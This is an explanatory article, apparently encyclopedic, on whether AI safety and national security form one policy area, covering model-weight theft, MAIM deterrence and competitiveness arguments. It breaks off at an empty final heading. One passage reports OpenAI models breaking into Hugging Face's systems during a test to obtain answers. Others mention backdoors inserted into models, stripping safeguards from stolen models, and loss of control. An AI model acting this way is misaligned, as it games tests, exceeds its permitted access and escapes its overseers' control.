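# AI safety and national security: whether they are one policy area, and the dispute over protecting AI models from theft

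## What AI safety, AI security and national security mean

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. AI security is the effort to protect those systems, and the companies that build them, from people who would steal, alter or sabotage them. National security is a much older idea. It means a government's protection of the state from threats to its survival or basic functioning, above all from hostile foreign powers, and it gives officials legal powers they lack in ordinary policy. As AI models have grown more capable, governments have started to handle the three together, and people who want safety rules have started to defend them on security grounds. Both practices are disputed, partly because different groups use the terms to mean different things.

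### Safety and security

*What is AI Safety?*, an explainer from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, defines AI safety as covering accidents, misuse and loss of human control. A medical tool misreading symptoms is an accident, and a fraudster using a chatbot to write convincing letters is misuse, even though the model works properly. Loss of control, the most speculative of the three, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, also counts malicious misuse and malfunction as safety failures.

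Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose excluding misuse from AI safety. They sort harms by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. For example, if noise on the line garbles a message, the recipient can detect the error with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against her requires a code computed with a secret key that she doesn't have. The damage to the message may be identical in the two cases, but the defences require different methods and expertise. Under this scheme, a chatbot that gives an honest user wrong medical advice has a safety problem, while one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code has a security problem. International policy documents, however, have mostly kept misuse under safety,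 and governments usually use "AI safety" in this broader sense.

The meaning of "safety" has also broadened in other ways. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has come to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms to mental wellbeing. They do not say whether this change is good. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), keep to the engineering tradition. They argue that safety should centre on lives, the environment and critical assets, and that nobody can assess it "in general", only for a particular use.

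People mostly agree on a narrow sense of AI security. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts described it as protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more widely. It sets out an agenda for the field, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The agenda covers model theft, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that attack the computers they run on. The last item is very close to what others call loss of control. The agenda also asks for shared terminology, which seems fair. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that adoption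 of the agenda could expand their market.

Some governments use "security" even more broadly. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses the word for harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). In Chinese, one word, *ānquán*, means both safety and security.

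Even on the narrow definitions, each field depends on the other. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, so poor security can cause a safety failure. A model that acts on whatever text it reads has a flaw in its behaviour that attackers can use to extract secrets. Lin and colleagues point out that the two fields can also conflict, because opening a system to inspection helps people find its faults but may also show attackers where it is vulnerable.

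### National security as a ground for state action

What a government may do once it invokes national security matters more for policy than the term's exact definition. The government can keep its evidence secret and bring in intelligence agencies, which hold classified information about attackers that AI companies cannot see. It can also impose export controls, which are legal restrictions on transferring goods, technology or information to foreign countries or foreign nationals. When someone sues, courts tend to defer to the government more than they otherwise would.

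The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is an example of that last point. Congress had barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent gave up control, on the ground that China could collect data on 170 million American users. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then used an intermediate standard of review, which required the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Because the case involved national security and foreign policy, the Court held that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and it upheld the law.

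Courts do not always defer to the government on national security. In 2020 President Trump cited national security when he tried to restrict TikTok by executive order, and federal courts blocked the restrictions because they exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The Court described its 2025 ruling as narrow, and that case involved a security rationale backed by a statute and a social media app under foreign control. The ruling therefore does not settle how judges would treat an order against an American AI developer.

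Companies also invoke national security, often to avoid rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this in the advice OpenAI, Google and Amazon sent to the US government on its plan for AI. It argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat choices with several reasonable answers as yes-or-no questions of survival, and regulation becomes very hard to defend. Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for the general process in which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, which then justifies exceptional measures and less debate. Calling AI a national security issue therefore does not by itself favour strict or loose rules.

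### Why a stolen model matters

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations. Its output depends on the input and on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly against examples, and the final weights are saved as a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model without needing anything from the developer.

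Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that has proposed a five-level scale for protecting weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for roughly 12 trillion words of output. These figures are from 2024, but the exact ratio hardly matters to the argument.

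A thief who has the weights still needs computers to run the model, some technical skill, and knowledge of the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The weights themselves may partly reveal the architecture. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

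A thief can avoid the developer's safeguards. Companies monitor how customers use their models and can cut off an account, but those protections run on the company's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. Other safeguards are in the model itself, which has learned to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy still has these, but whoever holds it can remove them with a modest amount of further training on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief, unlike a company, has no reputation or customers to lose.

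The developer also cannot undo the theft or leak of a model. A hosting website can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain, and the developer cannot correct them. The same is true of open-weight models, except that their developers chose to publish them for anyone to download.

RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of theft as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful spy would not announce it. The argument for guarding weights rests mainly on how bad a theft would be, and much less on past thefts.

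*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier, the highest capability that exists at the time, by 3 to 12 months, depending on the task. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, but within a year or so it may offer little that a freely downloadable one does not.

### Weights, insights and outputs

The know-how behind AI models is worth stealing, as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, covers this know-how, which includes network designs, ways of cleaning data, training methods and techniques for running a finished model faster. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

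Insights are also much harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers. An insight may be written down in code and in a slide deck and known to forty people, and some of the most valuable insights can be explained briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party.

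Stolen weights and stolen insights also give the thief different things. Stolen weights provide a single model that works straight away. A stolen insight is useful only to somebody with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every model they build. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved each model they trained afterwards. The weights are probably more valuable to a small criminal group, while a state with its own AI industry could easily gain more from the insights.

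A model's outputs, the answers it gives its users, can also be used to copy some of its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models, but they can also do it to a competitor's model through the service that the competitor sells to the public. This doesn't require access to the weights, so even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that six China-based firms had distilled American models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, on an industrial scale.

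### Which risks belong to which field

Policy texts mix safety and national security heavily. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scored documents from 0 to 100 on how closely their language matched a description of each theme. Twenty policies in its "safety and security" group averaged 53.3 on their own theme and 54.7 on national security. The scores are close partly because both descriptions include cybersecurity. Protecting infrastructure and defending against cyberattacks made up 35% of the national-security description, and cybersecurity made up 15% of the safety and security description, so a text about cybersecurity scores on both. The result is decent evidence that the fields overlap on cybersecurity, but poor evidence that they are the same field.

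Some risks belong to both AI safety and national security. If a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model, stripped its safeguards and used it to hack hospitals and power companies, that would be both misuse of an AI system and an attack on the country. Protecting the model's weights helps prevent such an attack and so serves both fields.

Other risks are matters of safety alone, at least in their cause. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Hugging Face suffered a security breach, but it happened because the models pursued a goal in a way their developer had not intended, not because an enemy attacked. Better protection of the models' weights would not have prevented it. Biased decisions about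 people are a more ordinary case, since a medical system can be secure against hackers and still serve some patients worse than others. Bias is also the risk most easily left off the list, and not only because of a security framing. The *International AI Safety Report* covered it in 2025 but omitted it in 2026, when the report narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems.

Some risks belong to national security alone. A rival's armed forces could gain an advantage by adopting AI faster, even if nobody steals anything and every system works as its owners intend. A defence ministry would rank this among its top worries, but safety research itself has no remedy for it. The obvious response is to adopt AI faster too, which can make accidents and loss of control more likely.

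People disagree about whether AI safety and national security should be one policy area. Supporters of integration think AI safety should be part of national-security policy, which has the money and the legal powers. Supporters of separation think safety should keep its own aims, standards and institutions, because risks that don't involve a foreign enemy would otherwise be given lower priority. A second question is what a security measure must be shown to do before a government or company adopts it. One answer, the competitiveness test, is that it must preserve or extend the adopter's lead over its rivals. Another is that it must reduce harm, whoever is ahead. Guarding model weights is a good case for testing these answers because people on every side can support it for different reasons.

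## The case for treating AI safety as part of national security

Supporters of integration usually start from the theft of models, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier models are becoming decisive in military and economic competition.
2. Rival states will therefore try to steal them.
3. A stolen model runs without its developer's safeguards.
4. Every other safety measure therefore depends on preventing theft.
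5. Only a state can defend against another state's spies and hackers.

If all five steps are right, AI safety needs intelligence agencies and security budgets, because one theft of a model could undo the rest of the safety work.

### Theft and the other safeguards

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from the first half of 2025, argues for protecting internal models from theft. These are models that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research. They are more advanced than anything on sale, and some speed up AI research, so a thief would also gain help with developing every later model. As evidence that people want such secrets, the piece cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the case of a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade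 secrets. Both cases involved know-how rather than the weights of a frontier model.

The piece also argues that companies need a government's help. Intelligence agencies could give them secret briefings about foreign attackers, as they already do for operators of critical infrastructure. This is a good argument, but the help may not be enough, since the piece lists the US State Department among the recent victims of Chinese hackers.

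If theft defeats every other safeguard, as proponents claim, then it is a safety problem as well as an espionage problem. Mahmood (2026) makes this case in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Mahmood calls it trivial to remove a stolen model's safeguards and says no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier technology.

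Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, but only from the stolen copy. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons and to be honest with the engineers who supervise it. A foreign agency that steals the model can remove the refusals, so the refusal training does nothing to restrain that agency. The honesty training still protects the company and its customers. The claim that theft defeats safety work is therefore mostly right about safeguards against misuse, but much too strong for the rest of AI safety.

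Theft could still harm the rest of AI safety indirectly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that theft would undermine work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. It would most likely do so by leaving less time for that work. A careful developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for testing, but not if a less careful rival has the same model. This is a reasonable worry, though it assumes that the leading developer would use the time for safety.

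Mahmood also unintentionally weakens the claim. He estimates that open-weight models take three months on average to catch up with the frontier, and accepts that neither developers nor the US government can limit their spread. If he is right, perfect protection of a released model's weights would delay the spread of its abilities by only about three months. The argument is stronger for internal models, which may be further ahead of anything people can download.

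### What officials said about Mythos

Until recently, the claim that AI models are strategically decisive was mainly a forecast, but in June 2026 officials offered some direct evidence for it. Mythos is a line of models from the American company Anthropic, which restricts access to them because they are so good at finding security flaws. On 11 June Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Warner attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

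An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a red-team test, in which friendly testers play the attacker, rather than an outside breach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

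The difference between the two accounts matters because a model that finds a flaw in a system may still be unable to use it to break in and get out again. Neither account covers how serious the flaws were or how much access the testers gave the model at the start. A tester who starts inside a network will find more than a foreign hacker who has to break in first. The official's version is safer to rely on, and it is still alarming because these systems are among those the US government tries hardest to protect.

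Sceptics mostly questioned whether Mythos was special. Finley reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They wanted the government to lift a directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, arguing that it deprived defenders of good tools. If they are right, AI hacking is still a national security matter, but guarding one company's weights would do less to counter it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also thought defenders could benefit, warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026,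 *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

The fullest proposal for making AI safety part of national security covers much more than theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should treat AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper lists three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. It proposes deterrence to stop states from racing recklessly towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The third part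 of the strategy, competitiveness, covers a state's own strength, including domestic chip factories, drones and legal rules for AI agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin the deterrence part with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this only made research ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. The country that did it might gain weapons that nobody else could defend against. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is the likely outcome of a recursion at full speed.

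They fear that leaders would take the risk anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above ten per cent.

A rival would suffer whether the leading country succeeded or lost control, so it has a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

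- spying on a developer's communications, staff and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, making chips fail more often or degrading a training run
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

The largest data centres are hard to hide, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. A government that expects sabotage therefore has less reason to start a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists by default, but they want states to make it more stable. They suggest that states agree on what each rung of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check that projects stay within agreed limits. Their eventual aim is a slow recursion under international supervision.

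Protecting weights belongs to the nonproliferation part, which relies heavily on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. They compare weights and research ideas to instructions for making bioweapons, which cannot be recalled once public. Rivals have cooperated on nonproliferation before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's loose nuclear and chemical materials because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. For the same reason, China and the United States might agree never to release the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist.

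The comparison helps explain why enemies might cooperate, and it fits chips fairly well, since they are physical objects that few companies can make. It fits model weights badly because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, whereas stolen uranium is missing from the store and nobody can duplicate it. Chip controls would also weaken over time. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for training about every eight months, a run that needs 6,400 chips today would need 100 in four years. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent defence and say it gives time to build others.

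They also reject the last step of the theft argument in its usual form. They want weights protected from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who would leak them on principle, but call security against a superpower "implausible" because it would take years of extreme effort and drive out Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. So in the best-known plan for making AI safety part of national security, they knowingly leave American weights exposed to the Chinese state.

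### Would mutual sabotage deter anyone?

Most critics of the plan have focused on MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful in AI. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, and a country could take each one without clearly crossing a line. Outsiders may also misjudge how capable a hidden project is.

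Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. This answers only part of the objection, because everyone would know if the grid went down and only the response would be uncertain, whereas other countries might not know whether a secret AI project had crossed the red line.

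*Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the plan assumes rivals can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Its author, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary.

Another objection is that neither country would dare to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of answering a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He thinks MAIM would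 leave each side watching the other for an ambiguous signal to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce them.

Even a believable threat might not stop a determined country. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because a racing country would have to spend money protecting its project and would have reason to choose less dangerous methods. That reply is sensible, but it supports only the smaller claim that MAIM would slow a race, rather than deter it.

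*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast with nuclear weapons mathematically. The paper considers a state that is thinking about a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the fixed cost of acting. The state breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives:

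V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If the damage from retaliation, D, is 100, I is 1 and π is one in ten, the prize must be worth 910, or about nine times D, before a strike makes sense. In an AI race the loser has no comparable way to retaliate, because the winner dominates it completely. Waiting isn't safe either, since everyone suffers if the leader loses control. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept much of this. They say MAIM works by disabling a project before anyone wins, not by threatening retaliation. The plan then depends on how reliably sabotage works, and nobody has tested that against a project of this size.

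Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument, with China as the country trying to stop an American project. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three hold is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that an argument can be unlikely to hold overall even when each step is more likely than not.

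Delaney also argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want model weights protected at SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Such strong security would hide projects from rivals and make cyberattacks less effective, which would make physical attacks more likely. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by one of the plan's authors, describes stealing weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. By contrast, the Effective Altruism Forum post calls for a public-private partnership to reach SL5. Both sides treat AI as a national-security problem, but they disagree about whether the strongest protection for weights is desirable.

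### Winning the race or restraining it

Other versions of integration involve the same disagreement. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of defence projects. He thought superintelligence would be "utterly decisive" in military competition and that the research secrets behind it were already at risk, so he saw security as a way to win. He feared that a Chinese lead could produce a lasting totalitarian world order, and expected the US government to take over the most advanced AI research.

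Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly against this view. They argue that satellites would easily spot a giant government project to build superintelligence, and that China would attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority.

Mahmood's strategy for the America First Policy Institute is closer to Aschenbrenner's. Its four pillars are government understanding of AI, American leadership, denying AI to adversaries, and preparing for AI-enabled threats. It calls for wider deregulation of AI infrastructure to extend the American lead. It also calls for ways to "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects, and would make adversaries prove that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. This resembles MAIM but is not mutual. Mahmood does not propose that the United States accept the same inspections, so a rival would have little reason to agree to them.

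The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focuses more on how the government would respond if something went wrong. In its November 2025 report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers want officials to be able to detect new AI risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents. They recommend making CAISI, the government's AI testing body, the lead agency for AI risks, improving legal protection for whistleblowers, and planning for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. They call risk management a condition of American leadership, and cite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as accidents that set back the nuclear industry for decades. Most of these measures would be useful with or without a race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, goes further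 and advises against building policy around either winning the race or slowing it. It recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

It is also unclear whether better security would speed up an AI race or slow it down. Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, suggests that it could speed the race up, because companies have more reason to pay to train models if others can't easily steal them. Companies might indeed gain little from training models that anyone could steal, but weak security has not deterred investors so far. Egan and colleagues report that four American companies alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI during 2025. Very strong security could instead slow the race by slowing research. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, it would probably slow safety research considerably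 too.

### The political argument

The case for integration is partly practical. National security has money, legal powers and support in both American parties, while AI safety has few institutions of its own. The Cipher Brief's proposals mostly extend existing arrangements, such as a Department of Energy programme that shares information about cyber threats with electricity companies. A bipartisan group of senators had already endorsed a similar information-sharing centre for AI.

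Mahmood's paper is probably better evidence that the approach works on people whom safety advocates would struggle to reach. Mahmood urges the government to reject "safetyism" and "doomerism", but also recommends independent government testing of frontier models, more AI experts in federal agencies and plans for AI-enabled biological attacks, and warns of "large-scale malfunction" as AI agents take on more important work. Safety advocates have asked for much the same. However, a think tank's proposal doesn't guarantee funding, and politicians who fund protection against Chinese hackers may see no reason to fund research into whether American models deceive their developers.

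### Risks that the argument leaves out

The theft argument applies most to deliberate misuse by whoever obtains a model. It applies less to sabotage, which is also a security problem, because a company could keep every copy of its weights and still release a model that someone else had corrupted. Mahmood thinks adversaries could probably insert hidden malicious behaviour into American models, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe.

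It helps even less with failures that involve no enemy, such as accidents and biased decisions. None of Mahmood's four pillars covers such harms, and secrecy or emergency powers would be hard to justify for dealing with them.

Loss of control is the most important case because proposals to treat AI safety as part of national security handle it so differently. Protecting model weights from theft does not prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models. Aschenbrenner took the risk seriously but wanted to solve it while winning the race. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it gives rivals a reason to stop racing. They also recommend compulsory testing of safeguards against misuse, along with containment and monitoring of AI systems that do research. These recommendations address dangers from the models themselves, so they would make sense even if no foreign state wanted to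 steal anything.

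## The case that security measures must serve competitiveness

Compulsory testing and monitoring can reduce danger even if nobody wants to steal a model, but they take time. Many people in the Trump administration and the AI industry would first ask whether the delay would make the United States lose its lead over China. Under the competitiveness test, the answer determines whether the measures are justified.

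### How the test works

Supporters of the test believe that the greatest danger in AI is a hostile rival getting ahead. The leading country could gain military and economic advantages that others cannot match. Rivals keep catching up, so it has to move fast to stay ahead. Supporters conclude that a measure that slows its developers harms national security unless it protects more of the lead than the delay takes away. For example, a measure that removes a 20% chance of losing a six-month lead saves 1.2 months on average, so it passes the test if it delays the developer by less than that.

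The same reasoning applies to safety. If American companies slow down to make their models safer, Chinese companies may build equally dangerous ones a few months later, perhaps with less care. The leading country also encounters new dangers first. If an American model turns out to be good at designing weapons, the US government has some time to prepare before an enemy has a similar model. A country that is behind may not learn that models can do this until someone uses one that way.

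The test has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, anyone who wants to slow developers down must show that the benefit is worth the delay, but the benefit can include lives saved or fraud prevented. Under the strong version, harms count only if they affect the lead. Suppose two weeks of extra testing would stop a model from giving some patients dangerous advice. Good evidence of the harm could justify the delay under the weak version, but not under the strong one unless a scandal over the advice would drive away so many customers that the company fell behind.

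The weak version is fairly ordinary caution about regulation. The strong version is much harder to defend, and few people state it openly, but it is easy to adopt without meaning to when "we must not lose our lead" is the only reason anyone gives.

### Vance's speech in Paris

The best-known statement of this outlook came in February 2025, when Vice President Vance said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He feared that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and thought it would hurt small firms most, since they struggle to pay for compliance. He said some had blocked European users to avoid the EU's data protection law.

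Vance also argued that when "a massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question is fair, but regulation may benefit both. Large companies also lobby against rules. A month after the speech, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House to override state AI laws.

He was much firmer about theft. He promised to safeguard American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities. Near the end he added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". This sounds like the weak version, though he did not explain how serious a safety concern must be to justify a delay.

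### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* turned much of the speech into policy. Its signatories included David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto. The plan describes a race for global dominance in which whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It lists protection against theft under the heading of accelerating innovation, along with removing red tape.

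The passage on theft in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, consists of two sentences and one recommendation. It starts from the need to maintain American leadership and recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with CAISI, help leading developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders. It sets no minimum security standard and gives the companies no new duties.

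The White House was more demanding about data centres for military and intelligence agencies. It wanted new technical standards for these centres, which it said must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The same foreign spies would presumably like to steal the best commercial models, but the plan only offers help with protecting those. The competitiveness test could explain the difference, because applying the same standards to companies might slow their research, while applying them to government data centres does not.

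The plan also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, although it leaves the decision to them. The White House hoped that businesses and researchers around the world would adopt these models as their standard, and it saw "geostrategic value" in that. Chinese companies can download the models too, but publishing them is easier to reconcile with the promise to prevent theft if the aim is to stay ahead, because secrecy can preserve a lead in capability and publication can extend a lead in adoption.

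Some safety research passes the test because it makes AI more useful. The plan recommends more work on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a particular output), on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to trick. According to AGORA's copy, this is because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. Safety researchers would welcome the money whatever the reason, but an argument based on military usefulness gives little support to research on problems that do not concern the armed forces.

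The White House treated consumer protection less favorably. It ordered a review of past investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to check that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

The plan does not apply the strong version throughout, however. It would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. It also calls for real enforcement rather than relying on laboratories' promises to comply. These measures do almost nothing to keep America ahead in AI, so the plan evidently treats preventing a biological attack as worth some trouble in its own right. It probably helped that the trouble would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers, not on AI developers.

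### What OpenAI and Google asked for

Both companies had already made similar arguments on 13 March 2025, when they submitted advice on the plan. In OpenAI's submission, its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He thought R1 was at best level with several American models but showed how close the competition had become.

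Lehane complained mainly about state laws. Legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. This is the best argument in his submission, because a rule that binds only one competitor can change who is ahead. He counted the bills but did not estimate how far any of them would set American companies back.

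He proposed that companies voluntarily work with the government on testing and share what they learned about risks, in return for protection from state rules and secret intelligence about foreign spies. He was more guarded about restrictions on exporting model weights, saying that these, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against the need to get American models adopted instead of Chinese ones. But he accepted that data centres in allied countries might have to meet security requirements, including protection for weights and checks on staff.

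Lehane also gave a good example of how the weak version should work. He said the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial security checks, with "no clear evidence of additional protection" for government data. The delay is specific, and the programme's defenders could try to show that the longer process protects data better. OpenAI would gain from faster approval, so someone else should check the figures.

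Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) makes much the same case. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and had often ignored the harm done by bad regulation. It objected to the Biden administration's export rules because they burdened American cloud companies, and it wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It also asked the government to share more information about threats to AI systems.

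Google supported some restrictions. It recommended keeping existing limits on how national security agencies use AI, as well as minimum standards for managing risk in high-impact uses. But those rules mainly bind the government as a customer, so a developer can support them more easily than rules about how it trains or releases its models.

### Sacks on voluntary review

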